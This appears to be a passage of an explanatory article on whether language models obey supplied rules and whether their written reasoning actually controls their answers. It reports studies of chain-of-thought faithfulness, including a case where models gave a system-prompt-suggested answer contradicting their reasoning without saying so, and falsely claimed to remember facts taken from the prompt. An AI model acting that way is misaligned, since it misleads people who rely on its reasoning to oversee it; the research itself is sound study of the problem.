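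With 1,000 rules, DynaRule averaged 89% accuracy, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the rules in its prompt. The comparison somewhat favours DynaRule, because its smaller model had trained on questions of this kind. DynaRule's answers depended on the supplied rules, since accuracy fell sharply when the researchers removed the correct ones. With 10,000 rules, its average fell to 57%, so even a purpose-built control mechanism becomes less reliable as the list grows.

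### Changing a step of written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, it can use each written step in the steps that follow, so the text could serve as memory, like the pairs of numbers in the divisor program. Suppose a model is applying the changed rule for the geometric mean to 16 and 9 and has written "16 + 9 = 25". An experimenter replaces 25 with 36 and lets the model continue. If the written sum controls the answer, the answer should now be 6. If it is still 5, the model either got the sum from somewhere else or detected the mistake.

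In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted a mistake into a model's reasoning, let the model continue from there, and checked whether its final answer changed. The written reasoning strongly affected the answer on some tasks but had little effect on others. On most tasks, larger models relied on it less.

An unchanged answer is ambiguous in these experiments because the model may have ignored the planted error or may have read the text closely and corrected it. A program would carry on with the wrong value. A clearer test would plant a change that is not an error, such as a different starting number that the rest of the reasoning could use consistently.

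More recent evidence also shows that a model's final answer can contradict its reasoning. While trying to build training data, Sutradhar and Roger collected responses in which a model reasoned its way to the correct result but then gave a different answer suggested by the system prompt, without mentioning the suggestion. They had filtered the responses, so this does not show how common the behaviour is. The models they trained also wrote that they remembered facts that had come from the prompt. In such cases, editing the written explanation might not change the answer, because something else caused it.

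In the Turing machine built from Gemini, by contrast, changing a symbol in the string changes the rest of the computation exactly as the rules require. At each step, the model receives only the rules and two symbols, so it has no record of the earlier value. In ordinary written reasoning, the model still has the original question and all the earlier steps, so it can work out the old answer again.
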